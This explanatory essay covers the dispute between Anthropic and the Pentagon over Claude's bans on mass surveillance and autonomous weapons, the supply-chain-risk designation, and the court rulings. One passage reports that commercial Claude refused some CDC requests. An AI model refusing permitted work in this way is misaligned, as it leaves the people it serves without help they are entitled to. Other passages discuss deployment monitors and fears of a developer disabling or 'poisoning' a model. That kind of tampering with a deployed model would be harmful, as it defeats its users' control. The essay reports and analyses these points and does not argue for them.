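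In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026, The Next Web) reports that emails released by a court show the dispute was over such guardrails, not access to the model. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made the demand general policy by requiring "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

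### What Anthropic could know about the Venezuela operation

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Media reports said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a software contractor, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts these reports from the appeals court's opinion.

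It is unclear what the Anthropic executive asked. The question could have been whether the use was moral or legal, or whether Claude could do the job. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the episode made him doubt whether the company would keep its software running. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. He thought the existing contract clearly permitted it, which seems right, since neither ban obviously covers the capture of a foreign president.

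Anthropic could have learned very little by itself about how the military used Claude, because it can't see the military's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Once the company has delivered a model to a military system, it can't change the model or shut it down.

Although Anthropic had never published Claude's weights, it had almost none of the control here that a company usually has when it serves a model over an API. Its position was closer to that of a drug manufacturer whose vials have already reached the prison. Only the contract supported the two bans, and Anthropic would probably learn of a breach only from a reporter or someone else in the supply chain. Asking the contractor was one of its few ways to check, and the Pentagon took the question as a warning sign.

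### The deadline of 27 February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said many other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats conflicted, since together they implied that Claude was both too dangerous for the military to use and too important for it to do without. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience"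 agree to the Pentagon's request.

At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during that time. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred a military aircraft maker from using Claude even for its payroll. The government's lawyers later conceded that no law allowed such an order. According to Lawfare's notes from a hearing, one of them said that Hegseth's power extended only to certain military procurements.

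Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here", but they did not reach a deal.

More than a hundred businesses told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions, and one partner switched to a rival model for its work with the FDA. Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions would cost it at least half of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

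### Whether the military used Claude against Iran

The military reportedly kept using Claude against Iran after the ban. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that the military had confirmed using AI, with humans making the final decisions, but "advanced AI tools" could mean Claude or a competitor's model. Using Claude would not have defied Trump's order, which gave the Pentagon six months to stop.

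According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic argued that this arrangement was contradictory because the Pentagon required it to keep supplying Claude while barring other contractors from using the company as a supplier. The Pentagon could reply that replacing software in the middle of a conflict takes time, and that a risk it could tolerate for six months might still be too great to accept permanently. That reasonably explains the phase-out, but it is hard to reconcile with Michael's claim that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation.

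On 26 March, a California judge suspended the ban. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* said in April that government employees and contractors could reportedly continue using Claude.

### The California ruling

Hegseth had used two laws that let the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers. The older one covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers manipulation by "any person", and only the D.C. Circuit can review decisions under it. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on 9 March.

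In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for protected speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the older law, which targets covert sabotage, not open disagreement over contract terms.

Lin relied heavily on the government's own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In the four-page memorandum that contained the government's whole rationale, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had not called the two limits a security risk during the two years they had been in place.

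The government also changed its explanation. Michael first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it could do neither, the government argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to deploy it.

Her ruling protected Anthropic from punishment but did not entitle it to sell to the military on its own terms. The Pentagon could still lawfully end its contracts and choose another supplier.

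### The appeals court and Anthropic's influence over Claude

The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation made under the 2018 law, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a conflict (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one.

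Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions that "remain trapped in amber". A company that trains a model not to do something could therefore "deny" the military one of its functions, even without a hidden switch. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

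This reasoning could apply to every AI developer, because they all shape their models through training. The government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Rao also used the phrase "black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In practice, then, Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term set it apart from other developers.

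The majority's worry still has some basis. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Nobody showed malice, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. But a soldier could meet a similar refusal at a much worse moment. The Pentagon's tests should catch many such failures before deployment, but probably not all.

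Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as covering deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

Both courts could be right about the laws they applied, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the older law's narrower definition. Their findings on motive are harder to reconcile. Lin found that Anthropic's refusal would not have led to these measures without the company's public criticism, while Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential term, not for its views on AI regulation.

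There is evidence for both explanations. Hegseth tied his 24 February threat directly to the contract term, which supports Katsas. But Michael was ready to sign a contract with Anthropic two days after describing the company as an unacceptable threat, which supports Lin. The refusal probably explains why the Pentagon wanted to replace Claude, but the public quarrel seems to better explain the attempt to cut Anthropic off from agencies and companies that had no role in the dispute.

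On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The technology trade group CCIA also criticises the ruling for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors less certain of their position (CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)).

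The case was still open in November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) said the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court reverses the panel in this case too, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

### Who should decide how the military uses a model?

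The government's best argument is that Congress and an elected commander-in-chief should set the limits on surveillance and weapons, not a technology company that answers to neither Congress nor voters. If every supplier attached its own list of forbidden uses, commanders would have to know all the lists and might discover a disputed clause in the middle of an operation. States made a similar argument against the drug makers, but an army may have only minutes to resolve a dispute, whereas prisons usually plan executions months ahead.

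The Pentagon also said that it wanted neither of the forbidden uses. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the military little, but the Pentagon objected to a private company having the right to refuse uses of its product.

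Anthropic can reply that the law sets a minimum for everyone but doesn't require a company to take part in everything that is legal. A government can also change the law after signing a contract, or interpret it in secret. The developer may know better than the buyer where its model fails. Anthropic also stated its limits openly, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

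The Pentagon can decide how to fight and buy its AI elsewhere, and Anthropic can decline the sale. Their positions conflict mainly over whether the government may punish Anthropic for refusing.

The government answers that Claude was already built into many contractors' products. The appeals court agreed that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every use. That is a reasonable case for taking Claude out of military systems, but it doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor should give it up for unrelated work.

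### How well Anthropic drew its limits

Anthropic's two bans would have been hard to apply even if the Pentagon had accepted them. An execution is a single event with a date, and a pharmacist can usually say whether a drug is for a patient, but surveillance and autonomy are matters of degree. "Mass surveillance" doesn't specify how many people an agency may monitor, or whether searching data bought from a commercial broker counts. A missile-defence system may have to fire before a person can react, so critics could fairly ask whether the weapons ban covers it.

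The surveillance ban also protected only Americans. That limit makes more sense as a way to stop a government from abusing its power over its own citizens than as a response to Claude's tendency to collect too much data, which could harm foreigners just as easily.

Michael's most practical complaint was about exceptions to Anthropic's red lines. He said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one. A commander could hardly rely on such a call, and the requirement gave some support to the charge that Anthropic wanted a veto over operations. But the call would have been a way to get an exception to a ban, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

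A more precise rule, such as requiring a named officer to approve each strike, might have worked better. The Pentagon could have checked its own compliance, though Anthropic still couldn't have. Clearer wording would not have met Hegseth's demand for unrestricted lawful use, but Michael's email in March suggests that the negotiators themselves might have accepted some version.

### A stronger buyer than a prison

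Prisons had little power over the companies that refused them, because sales for executions were worth almost nothing and no state in the drug cases is known to have retaliated against a manufacturer's other business. The Pentagon could threaten much more than the contract in dispute. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, but the company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. A supplier with more government business than Anthropic, or less money, might well have given in.

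The Pentagon also had other suppliers ready, whereas prisons did not once all 25 approved drug makers had objected to executions. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. In a staff memo obtained by the press, Amodei called the deal's reported "safety layer" "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor. If OpenAI can use that layer to block requests, it has a kind of control that Anthropic lacked on military systems.

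Hegseth's January memorandum makes it harder for AI companies to maintain shared limits on military use, because it requires OpenAI, Google, xAI and any other company selling AI services to the Pentagon to accept the same "any lawful use" clause. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but they did so in a personal capacity, and their employers decide what to sell.

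Texas and Missouri hid the pharmacies that supplied them. The Pentagon's AI suppliers are mostly well known, so investors, customers and employees can press them, but the military hides how it uses their products. Public pressure might persuade an AI company to demand a limit on use, as it persuaded Lundbeck, but neither the company nor the public could easily tell whether the military was complying.

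Anthropic could not withdraw the models it had already delivered, just as Fresenius Kabi could not take its propofol back from Missouri. But a military's model falls behind rival militaries' models within months, so the Pentagon eventually needs a new supply, as a prison does when its vials expire. When Anthropic refused its terms, the Pentagon looked for another source, as the states had done. It also persuaded an appeals court that Anthropic was a security risk because the Pentagon needed new versions from the company.
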